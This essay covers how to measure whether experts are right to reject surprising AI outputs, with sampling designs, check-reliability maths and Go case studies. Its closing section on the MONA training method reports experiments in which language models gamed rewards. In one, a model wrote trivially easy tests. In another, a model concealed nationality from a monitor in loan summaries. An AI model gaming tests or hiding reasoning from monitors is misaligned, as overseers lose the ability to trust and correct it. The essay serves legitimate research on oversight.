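These studies cover overrides in general, and most of the advice in them was not surprising in the way move 37 was. A judge may disagree with a bail algorithm's risk score, but the algorithm can recommend only release or detention, and every judge has considered both. The same goes for a mammogram score. PRAIM's warnings come somewhat closer, because each pointed to a spot that a radiologist had just looked at and thought harmless, but radiologists look for tumours in odd places every day.

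Chanda and colleagues have data on answers that were hard to justify, which is half of what makes an output surprising. Three physicians each rated the citations for CORA's answers to 192 questions. For 154 questions, at least two physicians thought that at least one citation supported the answer, and CORA was right on 93% of these. It was right on 25 of the other 38 (66%). Answers that seemed to lack support were wrong about five times as often, but most were still right. The physicians rated the citations, not their own surprise, so these figures are only a rough guide to surprising answers.

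The researchers in these studies might have counted a brilliant and unheard-of idea from a system as a mistake. An exam's answer key contains what experts already believe. A panel that rates whether advice is appropriate will tend to compare it with accepted practice, and a competent clinician should find little surprising in advice that fits local guidelines 99% of the time. The hotline study used the algorithm's own corrected score as its measure of truth. Of the methods in the table, biopsies and court records depend least on anyone's opinion of the advice. A biopsy can show whether there is a tumour, however odd the reason for looking. But researchers have used those methods on scores and warnings, where an AI could be unexpectedly right only about which person to worry about.

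## How to build an unbiased sample of expert overrides

The studies of radiologists, judges and doctors did not single out surprising outputs, so they don't show how often an output like move 37 is right when an expert rejects it. To find out, researchers could log every output the experts see, draw a random sample of the rejected ones, and have someone else determine which of those were right. Each step is simple, but a careless choice at any of them can reintroduce selection bias. People who study scientific journals have already tried several of these steps on another kind of expert rejection.

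### Manuscripts that medical journals rejected

*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946. Other journals later published 757 of the rejected manuscripts, so the study could compare their citation counts.

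The three journals rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, 12 of them by desk rejection, meaning that an editor turned the paper down without sending it to reviewers. This is weak evidence that the editors couldn't recognise outstanding work, because they rejected nearly everything. The journals had turned down about 92.4% of the papers that reached print. If they had picked their 62 papers by lottery, they would still have rejected all 14 top papers about one time in three (0.924^14 ≈ 0.33). Desk rejections made up more than 70% of all decisions, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014), so chance alone would put about ten of the 14 in that group.

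On the whole, the journals chose fairly well. Manuscripts that reviewers scored lower later got fewer citations, and desk-rejected manuscripts got fewer than those that editors sent for review. Later studies had similar results. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected manuscripts got about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* traced manuscripts rejected by one social-simulation journal and found that those published in other journals averaged about 14 citations, against 34 for the articles it had accepted.

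Siler and colleagues started from a list of submissions, which is the main thing to copy. Someone who started from famous papers and asked which journals had rejected them would have found the 14 and missed the other 743.

Their use of citations to measure quality is less worth copying. In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014), the BMJ's executive editor, pointed out that the journal's research editors choose papers for their likely effect on clinical practice and the breadth of their interest, and do not try to predict citations. A much-cited paper on a laboratory method could be a correct rejection for that journal. Citations also depend partly on the decision itself, because a paper probably gets more readers in *The Lancet* than in a small journal. A rejection can therefore lower the citation count that people later use to judge whether it was correct.

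A log of decisions without follow-up would be even less informative. According to the University of Vermont, researchers have obtained five years of peer-review records from *Science*, whose editors reject about 80% of submissions before review, and *Science Advances*, whose editors reject over 70%. Records like these show which papers editors rejected, but someone has to trace what happened to those papers to learn which rejections were mistakes.

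### What to log

A study of overrides should begin by defining its population, for example every output that one version of a system shows to the radiologists at two hospitals between March and August. It should log all of these outputs, including the ones the experts accept. Some experts reject an output by ignoring it, and a log that records only clicks on "reject" would miss those cases.

The accepted outputs also help to interpret the vindication rate. Suppose 10% of the rejected surprising outputs were right. If 80% of the accepted ones were right, the experts are good at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If only 12% were, the experts can hardly tell the difference, though the vindication rate is still 10%.

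Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, shows how much a one-sided check can miss. A language model had labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. About 95% of the postings it labelled remote really were, so the model would have passed the usual check. But it had missed 55% of the remote postings, and within groups of similar postings, the missed ones paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. As a result, the estimated effect of remote work on pay was nearly 40% too low. Checking only the outputs that experts accepted would be a similar mistake, and a tempting one, because the results of accepted outputs are the easiest to see.

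The log should include the expert's verdict, confidence and reason for each output, all fixed before anyone knows the outcome. Opinion of AlphaGo's move 37 changed within a day, so a researcher who asked for a verdict afterwards might have got a very different answer.

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, describe such a log for clinics. It records the patient's condition, the recommendation, the clinician's response (accept, modify or reject), what the clinician did instead, and the outcome. They warn that even ten seconds of form-filling per recommendation is too much in a busy clinic, so they want logging to take one or two clicks.

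They also list five reasons why clinicians don't follow a recommendation. Some clinicians know something about the patient that the system does not, and others have the same information but disagree. A clinician who agrees may still have no time that day, need a specialist's approval under a clinic's rule, or feel unable to prescribe a drug they have never prescribed before. These last three reasons are not judgements that the AI is wrong, so such cases are not overrides in the sense used here.

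Counting recommendations that clinicians skipped for lack of time as overrides could greatly change the result. Suppose clinicians leave 100 recommendations unused, 40 for lack of time and 60 because they thought the recommendations were wrong. Of the 40, 36 were right, and of the 60, six were right. The vindication rate for overrides is 10%, but it would appear to be 42% if the log didn't record reasons.

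Singh and colleagues expect to infer most reasons from patterns in the data. For example, if 85% of highly skilled clinicians accept a recommendation that one clinician rejects, they consider lack of skill the more likely reason. This may work for improving the recommendations, which is their purpose. But it would be a bad way to measure vindications, because it assumes that a lone dissenter is probably wrong, which the study should test. It is better to ask clinicians for their reasons, even though busy people will sometimes click the wrong one.

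### Measuring surprise in advance

Go has an unusually good measure of surprise. The figure of 1 in 10,000 for move 37 came from a network that predicted human moves. A study could count any move with a predicted probability below 1% as surprising, without asking for anyone's opinion. But to qualify for the sample, an output must also be hard to justify, and a low probability doesn't show that. AlphaGo's move 40 in game 5, for example, surprised professionals who saw at once that it was right. The expert therefore needs to make one more click in the log, to record whether they can see a good reason for the output.

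Most fields have no such network. Researchers could train one on experts' past decisions, but if it is closely related to the AI they are testing, it may rate that AI's oddest answers as normal. They could instead ask other experts, before showing them the AI's answer, what they would do, and call the answer surprising if none of them names it. This measure is crude when the panel is small. If one expert in five would have chosen the answer, a panel of five will fail to name it about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). With ten experts, this falls to about 11%.

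Researchers should set the threshold for surprise before they see any results. Otherwise, an output that worked may seem obvious in hindsight and be left out, or someone telling the story may exaggerate how strange it seemed. Researchers could also choose several thresholds in advance, such as 1% and 0.1%, and report the vindication rate at each.

### Drawing the checks at random

Once an expert has recorded an override, a computer should decide whether it gets a check. Neither the expert nor the AI's developer should have any influence on the draw. The chances can differ between cases, as long as each one is known and none is zero. This makes it possible to check more of the cases that matter most and then correct for having done so:

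estimated vindication rate = (1/N) × Σ (1 if checked and right, otherwise 0) / (chance of a check)

N is the number of overrides, and Σ means the sum over all of them. An output that had a one-in-ten chance of being checked counts as ten if it is checked and proves right. Across many possible draws, a right output with that chance would count as ten a tenth of the time and as zero otherwise, which averages one, so the estimate is correct on average.

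Suppose a hospital logs 1,000 overrides, of which 100 are high-stakes. Staff check all 100 and find that the AI was right in 20. They draw 90 of the other 900 at random and find it right in two. The estimate is

(20 / 1 + 2 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

Dividing successes by checks gives 22 out of 190, or 11.6%. That figure is nearly three times too high because high-stakes cases make up 10% of the overrides but more than half of the checks.

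The 4% is still uncertain because it is based on scaling up two successes in a sample of 90 to 20 among all 900. The true rate among the 900 could reasonably be between about 0.3% and 7.8%, which puts the overall rate between about 2% and 9%.

The correction is old, and Liu and colleagues use a version of it for outcomes that someone's decision has hidden. They need to assume that the visible outcomes are typical of the hidden ones, and a lottery makes this true by design. They also note that the EU's AI Act requires logging capabilities in high-risk AI systems, so some of the necessary records should soon exist, though someone would still have to run the lottery.

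Farahat recommends a pilot of 150 to 300 cases that covers every group, followed by a second round that concentrates on groups that are large or have mixed results. The number of checks in each group should be proportional to the group's size times the spread of its results. For a yes-or-no result, the spread is √(p × (1 − p)). Under this rule, the hospital in the example would have used about 145 of its 190 checks on ordinary overrides and only 45 on high-stakes ones. The hospital may have good safety reasons for checking every high-stakes case, but doing so makes the overall estimate less precise.

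### How many checks

For a simple random sample from a large number of overrides, the required number of checks is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected vindication rate and d is the acceptable margin of error.

| Expected vindication rate | Margin of error | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | about 100 |
| 20% | 5 points | about 250 |
| 5% | 2 points | about 460 |
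| 5% | 1 point | about 1,830 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | about 1,520 |

If there are only 1,000 overrides, about 310 checks are enough for the third row, because the sample then covers a large share of them.

A study that finds no vindications can still set an upper limit on their rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 checks with no vindications, the upper limit is therefore about 1%, so there could still be ten vindications among 1,000 overrides.

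The number of outputs to log is much larger than the number of checks. If 2% of outputs are surprising and experts reject half of those, 460 checks require at least 46,000 logged outputs. By Singh and colleagues' rough estimate, a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients handles 400 to 600 recommendations a week, so 50 clinicians would handle that many in about two weeks. A laboratory whose AI proposes 50 designs a month would need 77 years, so it would have to join with other laboratories or settle for a much less precise estimate.

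Checks on one expert's overrides also tend to give similar results, because people repeat their mistakes. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of checks by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of checks per expert and ρ measures how alike one expert's cases are. With ten experts, 46 checks each and a ρ of 0.05, the 460 checks provide about as much information as 140 independent ones. Adding experts therefore usually helps more than adding cases from the same experts.

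### Finding out who was right

The check must be independent of both the expert who rejected the output and the AI that produced it. Each method of checking can get the label wrong in its own way.

| Method | How it can miss a right output | How it can pass a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checking by computer | The AI has a sound argument but can't formalise it | The formal statement differs from the intended question |
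| A stronger engine | It searches too briefly, or has a different goal | It shares the AI's blind spots |
| An independent test | The effect is too small for the test to detect | A false positive |
| Carrying out the output | Bad luck | Good luck, or quiet repairs by the staff |
| Later consensus | The field still holds the belief behind the rejection | The output's fame persuades people |

Proof checking is the most reliable of these. In the test by Adamczewski and Bloom, the checking program compares the AI's theorem with a trusted copy and rejects any extra assumptions. It also repeats the check outside the AI's reach, so the AI can't pass by tampering with its own copy of the software. A pass therefore nearly settles the question, as long as the trusted statement expresses it correctly. If the AI fails to produce a formal proof, its claim could still be true, so a study should record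 the case as unresolved.

Purpose-built checking programs are less dependable. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a set of open problems, each with its own checker. In July 2026, the set's makers removed two problems because the checkers for them could not identify correct solutions reliably enough.

Checking overrides with a stronger engine is fast and inexpensive, but the engine's way of evaluating positions may derive from the program under test, as may be the case with KataGo and AlphaGo. Researchers should fix the engine's version and search time beforehand. They could also use two unrelated engines and leave a case unresolved when the evaluations conflict.

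Independent tests, such as the biopsies in the Swedish screening trial, work only where someone can check the AI's output without acting on it. Doctors can check for a tumour this way, but they have to try a proposed treatment to learn whether it works.

Trying rejected options at random has precedents in lending. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that Kreditech, a German lender, gave 1,967 customers small loans without first scoring their applications. They defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of customers accepted in the normal way, so the information was expensive, but it can be hard to do without. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), which also used a sample of loans approved at random, found that testing scoring models only on accepted customers made the models look too good. In one simulation, about 1.4% of the loans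 a model approved appeared likely to go bad, when the true figure was about 21%. An automated score made those rejections, but missing outcomes cause the same problem when an expert makes them.

Outcomes are a noisy guide to single decisions, though, since borrowers sometimes repay foolish loans and default on sensible ones. Suppose a clinic takes overrides where both options are safe and randomly assigns patients to the AI's treatment or the doctor's. If 70% recover with the AI's treatment and 60% with the doctor's, the AI's is better on average. But it could be better for 10% of patients and make no difference to the rest, or be better for 40% and worse for 30%. The trial results would be the same in both cases, so researchers can't use them to calculate a vindication rate for individual patients. They would have to decide in advance to judge the AI's advice by its average result for each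 type of case.

The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany ran a lottery of this kind for research grants of up to €120,000. In each round, according to Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, a jury picked the best 15 to 20 proposals. The foundation then put every proposal the jury considered fundable, including its favourites, into a drum and drew the same number again. In both groups, 60% of the projects led to publications. This suggests that the jury could not pick the most productive of the acceptable proposals, at least by that rough measure. It doesn't show that the jury's outright rejections were wrong, because those proposals never entered the drum. A study of overrides would have to include some proposals that experts rejected outright.

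Later consensus should be the last resort for judging whether an AI output was right. It takes years to form and is rarely independent. A famous output can change what experts believe, as move 37 changed how professionals play, and those same experts then judge whether the output was right. Also, experts who agree that a type of idea is worthless will seldom test it.

### Blind assessors and unresolved cases

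Whatever the method, people usually have to interpret the result. They should not know whether the AI or the expert proposed what they are assessing, or what the original verdict was. Farahat had people decide from the text whether a job was remote, sometimes with the salary visible. The relationship between their answers and salary was about three times as steep when they could see the salary. Farahat calls this suggestive, not conclusive, but hiding the source and the original verdict takes little effort.

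Hiding too much can damage the evidence. When Farahat removed every sentence that mentioned pay, 6% to 12% of the postings also lost the words that showed the job was remote. An AI's answer may be easy to recognise by its style, and an editor who disguises that style could accidentally remove the step that makes the answer correct. A reasonable compromise is for someone outside the study to put both the AI's proposal and the expert's alternative into a standard form and keep the originals so that others can check for lost content.

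Farahat also uses two readers, one of them a language model. They work separately, quote the words that decided each case, and settle disagreements by a written rule. Using a model saves money, but in a study of AI outputs it might make the same mistakes as the AI under test, so at least one human should read each case.

Some cases will stay open. All cases need the same deadline, because otherwise people will tend to keep hoping for a vindication in the interesting ones and give up on the rest. Researchers class any case still open at the deadline as unresolved and report the vindication rate twice, first counting all the unresolved cases as wrong and then counting them all as right. If 460 random checks produce 23 right outputs, 391 wrong ones and 46 unresolved, the vindication rate in the sample is between 5% and 15%. The unresolved tenth of the cases creates more uncertainty than sampling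 error does, so it may be better to make fewer checks and finish more of them.

The researchers should publish every result on a date they announce in advance, including a disappointing rate near zero. They should also release the log if privacy allows. Siler and colleagues had to keep their data confidential, so others can't reassess the rejected papers with a better measure than citations.

### Objections to the design

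Random checking raises a serious ethical objection when it requires acting on the AI's output. A doctor can't give every tenth patient a drug that the doctor believes is harmful, and a laboratory can't risk a fusion machine's coils to collect data. But an output can sometimes be checked without acting on it. The women in the Swedish trial had an extra scan, and a panel can review a dose that no patient received. Where no safe check exists, a safety committee can exclude the case before the random draw, but the case stays in the total and counts as unresolved.

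When the stakes are lower, people may accept a lottery more readily than researchers expect. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports that some members of the Volkswagen Foundation's jury had doubts at first but all came to favour the lottery, and that no applicants complained. The jury's review before the lottery probably helped, since most grantees in Knoke's account considered it crucial.

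The work needed to check overrides varies enormously between fields. In Go, a computer could do 460 checks in a few days at most. In mathematics, with two or three referees per proof as in First Proof, 460 proofs would need roughly 900 to 1,400 reports. A field that can't manage 460 checks could do 60. If none vindicated the AI, the vindication rate would probably be below 5%, which is low enough to reject the idea that experts are wrong half the time.

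Experts may also behave differently when they know their decisions are being logged. They might accept strange outputs to avoid looking stubborn, or reject more freely because a later check will catch any mistake. In the literature that Singh and colleagues review, override rates for medication alerts range from 46% to 96%. If a hospital's rate fell from 80% to 50% in the week the study began, the study would no longer be measuring the experts' usual behaviour. Old records, where they exist, can reveal such a change. Hiding individual results from managers and discarding the first month of data should also help. These steps don't remove the problem entirely, because an expert who is more careful under observation will also have a different vindication rate.

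The AI may be out of date before the study ends. Siler and colleagues published about ten years after the journals had made their decisions, a delay that would make the results useless for a system that lasts a few months. A study of AI needs short deadlines and a version number on every record. It could also run continuously, with 40 checks a month, and report the rates for both the latest year and the latest quarter.

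When a new version of the AI is released, researchers can run it on the logged cases. If it gives the same answer as the old version in 70% of them, the existing verdicts and checks still apply, and only the other 30% need new ones. Researchers would learn fairly quickly whether any improvement came from dropping outputs that experts had rightly rejected or from other changes. The findings about the experts should stay valid for longer, since people who are overconfident about one version will probably be overconfident about the next.

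### A protocol for AI reports of security flaws

Software security is a good place to start, because engineers can test a rejected report on a private copy of the program without harming anyone. Suppose the maintainers of twenty open-source projects use the same AI scanner, and it sends them 6,000 reports in six months. They reject 4,500, including 1,200 surprising ones. (These numbers are invented to show the scale.)

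1. Before the start, the projects publish the scanner's version, the dates and all the rules below. They keep the same version for the full six months and log every report, including the ones they accept.
2. The maintainer first sees one line that names the place and type of the supposed flaw, and clicks how likely it seems. After reading the full report, the maintainer clicks whether the explanation makes sense. A report is surprising if the first answer was below 5% and the second was no.
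3. The maintainer then chooses "real", "not real", "real but not worth fixing" or "no time", and adds a confidence level and a reason. Only "not real" counts as a rejection. The software locks the entry, and the project closes the rejected reports as usual.
4. A program draws the checks. It takes all 200 surprising rejected reports that describe a way to take over a computer, and 260 of the other 1,000 at random. It also draws 100 surprising reports that maintainers accepted, for comparison.
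5. An editor puts the 560 reports into a standard form and shuffles them. Two security engineers from outside the projects, who do not know the verdicts, each spend up to four hours on every report. A flaw is real if either engineer can trigger it and the other can repeat this. It is not real if both agree on a written explanation of why the code can't fail that way. Anything else is unresolved. This takes at most 4,480 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work.
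6. Each check ends 90 days after the maintainer's verdict. The engineers tell the project about any real flaw immediately.
7. The estimated vindication rate is (real flaws among the 200 + 1,000/260 × real flaws among the 260) / 1,200. If about 5% of the rejected reports are right, the margin of error is roughly 2 points, before any allowance for unresolved cases or for similar mistakes by the same maintainer. The researchers also report the rate separately for confident and unsure rejections.
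8. The projects publish all the results on the announced date, whatever they are, and hold back only the details of flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

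## When a low success rate still justifies a check

Suppose the study of security reports finds that only 2% of the surprising reports that maintainers rejected were right. Checking such reports instead of closing them would still be worthwhile if a real flaw could expose millions of users and an engineer can test a report in an afternoon. But a 2% chance of being right doesn't justify rewriting the program as the report suggests. People who ask experts to be open to strange AI outputs may mean that experts should check them or that experts should act on them, and acting usually requires a far higher success rate.

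### The thresholds for checking and acting

Let p be the chance that a surprising output is right although the expert thinks it wrong. The vindication rate for similar outputs provides an estimate, if someone has measured it on an unbiased sample. Let B be the benefit of using a right output and L the loss from using a wrong one, both compared with what the expert would have done instead. Let c be the cost of a check that always finds the truth. Rejecting the output has a value of 0, and the average values of the alternatives are

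acting at once: pB − (1 − p)L

checking, then acting only if the output is right: pB − c

Checking therefore beats rejecting when c < pB, and it beats acting at once when c < (1 − p)L.

Suppose p is 2%, B is 1,000, L is 200 and c is 5. Checking is worth 20 − 5 = 15, and acting at once is worth 20 − 196 = −176. On average, the expert will be right in 49 of 50 checks, but those 50 checks cost 250 and find one output worth 1,000.

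With the same B, L and c, checking beats rejecting once p is above 0.5% (c/B). Acting without a check beats rejecting only if p is above about 17% (L/(B + L)), and it beats checking only if p is above 97.5% (1 − c/L). So an expert who estimates p at 5% should check the output if possible and reject it otherwise.

Doctors have reasoned like this for decades. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of a suspected disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. The thresholds also depend on the test's reliability and risk, and for AI outputs the reliability of the check matters a great deal.

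### A check that makes mistakes

Suppose the check passes 90% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones. That sounds like a good check. But among 1,000 surprising outputs, only 20 are right and 980 are wrong, so it passes 18 right outputs and 49 wrong ones. Only about 27% of what passes is right. The average value of checking falls from 15 to about 3:

0.018 × 1,000 − 0.049 × 200 − 5 = 3.2

Checking is also the best choice over a narrower range of p, about 1.6% to 64% instead of 0.5% to 97.5%. A p of 2% now barely justifies a check, so if the expert has slightly overestimated p and it is really below 1.6%, rejecting would be better.

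Most of the loss comes from wrong outputs that pass the check, because wrong outputs are far more common than right ones. If the check passed 10% of wrong outputs instead of 5%, its value would be −6.6. Only about 16% of the outputs that passed would be right, which is below the 17% needed to justify acting. The expert should then reject the output whether or not it passes, so the check would not be worth running.

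The table compares several policies for 1,000 outputs.

| Policy | Right outputs used (of 20) | Wrong outputs used (of 980) | Average value per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act on everything | 20 | 980 | −176 |
| Perfect check | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Check that passes 90% of right and 5% of wrong outputs | 18 | 49 | 3.2 |
| Stricter check: 60% and 1% | 12 | about 10 | 5.0 |
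| Judging by plausibility: 20% and 5% | 4 | 49 | −10.8 |

The pass rates in the last row are invented, but the problem is real. Surprising outputs are hard to justify by definition, so a reviewer who asks only whether they seem plausible will reject most of the right ones. The wrong ones that pass will tend to have persuasive explanations, as when CORA's citations misled some of the dermatology physicians. Such a reviewer would do better to reject everything and save the 5.

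Reviewers can still reasonably use their sense of what is plausible to estimate p before the check. The check itself has to use other evidence, for example by running the code, measuring the sample or working through the proof line by line.

A second check can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Repeating the 90% and 5% check on everything that passed would leave about 16 right outputs and two or three wrong ones, and raise the average value to about 10. But two reviewers who judge by plausibility will probably accept the same wrong answers.

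Reviewers can also choose how strict to be. At a p of 2%, the stricter check in the table is better than the lenient one, although it loses 40% of the right outputs. At a p of 20%, the lenient one would be better, by 167 to 113. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that treating a test's error rates as fixed leads to recommending too little testing. The same could happen with AI outputs if an organisation tried a lenient check, found that it let through too many errors, and gave up on checking.

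### Where checking is cheap and where it is dangerous

Computer-checked proofs are close to the ideal case, because checking takes little time and effort and accepts almost no false proofs. A success rate of a few percent on hard problems is therefore acceptable, and much lower rates can be too. Computers can also check far more proofs than any group of mathematicians could referee. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof program started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by humans, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

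In a practice game, the player may not need to check the move before trying it. If a bad opening wastes an evening, L might be 5 instead of 200. Acting at once is then worth 20 − 4.9 = 15.1, slightly more than checking first.

In medicine, checking an unexpected diagnosis is often safe. Most of the MRI scans in the Swedish screening trial found no cancer, but few people would call them a waste. But checking an unexpected treatment means trying it, which may harm the patient, so there is little to gain from checking first. A clinical trial limits that harm to a small group, and many later patients may benefit, but it is slow. Silver and Sutton, who are generally enthusiastic about AI that learns from experience, accept that drugs designed with AI will still need real-world trials.

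A perfect check would make L irrelevant to the choice between checking and rejecting, since no wrong output would go into use. With an imperfect check, L can easily be the deciding factor. If a wrong output could wreck a machine and L is 100,000, a check that passes 90% of right outputs is worth running only if it passes no more than about one in 7,500 wrong outputs. The fusion physicists were therefore sensible to forbid the strange use of their coils.

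### What Go players gained

Go players had an easy and fairly sound check within about a year of move 37, and there is good evidence that they benefited. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they had KataGo choose a move in the same position and compared the estimated chances of winning after each. A human move scores 100 if it is as good as KataGo's, and loses a point for each percentage point by which its chance of winning is lower.

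The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the novel move, the first to create a sequence that nobody had played before in their database. Novel moves began to come earlier after superhuman programs arrived, although the growing number of past games should have made them come later.

Before those programs, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, so the gap shrank to roughly 0.09. Professionals had become much better at choosing novel moves, but those moves were still very slightly worse on average than others, so the results don't support playing novel moves for their own sake.

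Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether the players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, and when they removed all of these, the quality of the rest still improved. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, where almost every position is new and memory is of little use, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. They also added 600,000 moves from games between AIs to the older records, so that a copied AI move would no longer count as novel, and the increase in novelty barely changed.

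The findings don't establish whether novelty caused the better play. Using KataGo to evaluate that play is also somewhat circular, since professionals who study with such programs may come to share their errors. But KataGo is so much stronger than any human that this can hardly explain the whole improvement.

Other research suggests that access to a program mattered more than AlphaGo's example. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of moves stayed fairly stable until a free engine came out in early 2017, nearly a year after the match in Seoul. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points, with younger players improving more. The review also describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the engine, did not improve significantly,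 while their peers with access did. Both groups could have heard about move 37, but the soldiers had no engine to check whether an odd move they were considering worked.

The effect on openings was smaller than many players felt at the time. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* measures how much the mix of openings shifted over the centuries and finds that the burst of change in 2018 was brief and modest by historical standards, much smaller than the mass disappearance of moves in the mid-20th century.

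In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied play beyond the opening. They used KataGo to estimate how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another, and found that professionals now keep more of the board unsettled at once than they did before AlphaGo. The rise was steepest in 2016–2019 but began around 2008, when much weaker programs were appearing, so AlphaGo can't have started it. Human errors still pile up late in the middle game, as the fights accumulate. Players seem to have become willing to enter harder positions, but they still don't handle them as well as the engines do.

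### The Diplomacy opening

Markus Zijlstra, the Diplomacy expert who won't play Diplodocus's full opening as Germany, has also learned a good deal from the program. In Diplomacy, seven players command the European powers before the First World War, and in the version Diplodocus plays they can't talk to each other. The opening builds fleets to attack Scandinavia. Fleets are little use for defending Germany, so the plan depends on France not attacking Germany's weak western border. Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that most people playing France left the border alone because they thought a Germany full of fleets was no threat to them.

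The program's record is good but not overwhelming. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports a tournament in which one version of Diplodocus ranked first among the 43 participants with at least five games. Its average score was 27%, compared with 25% for the best human and 14% for an equal share. The margins of error were too wide to show that it was better than the top humans. The results also cover its play as every country, so they are only indirect evidence for the German opening.

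Zijlstra adopted parts of the program's style but not the riskiest one. He now pushes early for areas that are easy to hold, such as Scandinavia and Iberia, and tries to ally with France when he plays Germany. In one tournament, focusing on safe areas helped him match the program's results for a long time. He says experience teaches humans to hang back, see who is friendly and then commit, which gives more consistent results.

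His refusal is reasonable even if he is right that the opening would raise his average. Suppose his usual opening scores 40 points every time, while the naval one scores 100 in 45% of games and 0 in the rest. The naval opening averages 45, but a player who needs 40 points to qualify for a final should refuse it. Dharna and colleagues similarly argue that programs trained for the highest expected reward leave little margin for bad outcomes, while humans often give the worst case more weight. L in the formulas above therefore depends on what a person is trying to achieve, and an expert can agree with an AI about every probability and still turn down its advice.

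The opening might also stop working if enough people copied it. It did well partly because French players misjudged it, and they would presumably learn to attack.

### Training an AI on human approval

Diplodocus had already learned moves that Zijlstra would never have approved in advance, so he could study them. People disagree about whether developers should let an AI learn such moves. An AI that learns from results can discover good strategies that no human would have endorsed, but it can also learn bad ones without anyone noticing.

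Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that gives up some of those discoveries for the sake of safety. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA rewards an action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval, which is a judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it leads to:

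ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

With MONA, the AI has no incentive to set up a long plan that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with this method, because the foresight behind it surprised humans.

MONA's developers think the loss in performance could be worth accepting because most rewards are less reliable than winning at Go. In one of their experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that bad code would pass. With MONA, it earned a lower score in training but wrote code that did better on proper tests. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries. In the data, nationality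 always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Although a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, the model with ordinary training learned to hide it in the wording. The model trained with MONA did not, and it scored about as well as is possible using cash flow alone.

Silver and Sutton see human judgement as the bigger problem. They argue that if raters decide what is good before seeing the consequences, they put an "impenetrable ceiling" on the AI, which can never learn a strategy that the raters undervalue. They would reward it for measured results instead, such as exam scores for a tutor or the strength of a new material. They admit that AIs acting on their own for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that the AIs' reasoning may become harder to interpret. But they expect that people could correct a bad reward when they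 notice its effects. Farquhar and colleagues differ from them mainly on this point, because they worry about harmful strategies that nobody notices.

Suppose training could produce 1,000 strange strategies, of which 20 are good and worth 1,000 each. The measured reward favours those 20 but also mistakenly favours ten bad ones. If each bad one does 200 worth of damage, learning from results gains 20,000 − 2,000 = 18,000. Overseers who recognise only two of the good strategies and approve none of the bad ones gain 2,000. Approval becomes the better choice once each bad strategy does more than 1,800 worth of damage. In Go, the measured reward is never wrong, so requiring approval would have lost good moves without preventing any damage. Farquhar and colleagues had much more capable systems in mind for MONA and do not recommend it for those of early 2025, whose possible damage they considered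 limited.

The example leaves out that overseers can also approve bad actions. MONA doesn't prevent harmful actions that look good in a single step, such as flattering the user. Showing overseers more of the consequences doesn't necessarily help. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it, and the trained model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone.

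Requiring human approval may also rule out fewer good moves than either side assumes. Filan (2025), who interviewed the MONA co-author David Lindner for a podcast, doubts that move 37 is a good example of what approval would miss, because Lee and the commentators took it seriously once they saw it. Filan thinks some of the AI's new opening moves are better examples, but that people could often see their point by looking ten moves ahead. Lindner replied that people are much better at judging ideas than at inventing them, and gave the example of approving a student's research proposal that he would not have thought of himself.

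That is probably right, but a move needs more than to avoid rejection to survive this kind of training. The overseer must rate it above the ordinary alternatives, and Filan agrees that the commentators did not see why move 37 was the best move. To help settle the matter, Filan suggested training a program like AlphaGo with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval, and measuring how far it surpasses that amateur. Lindner called this a great proposal.

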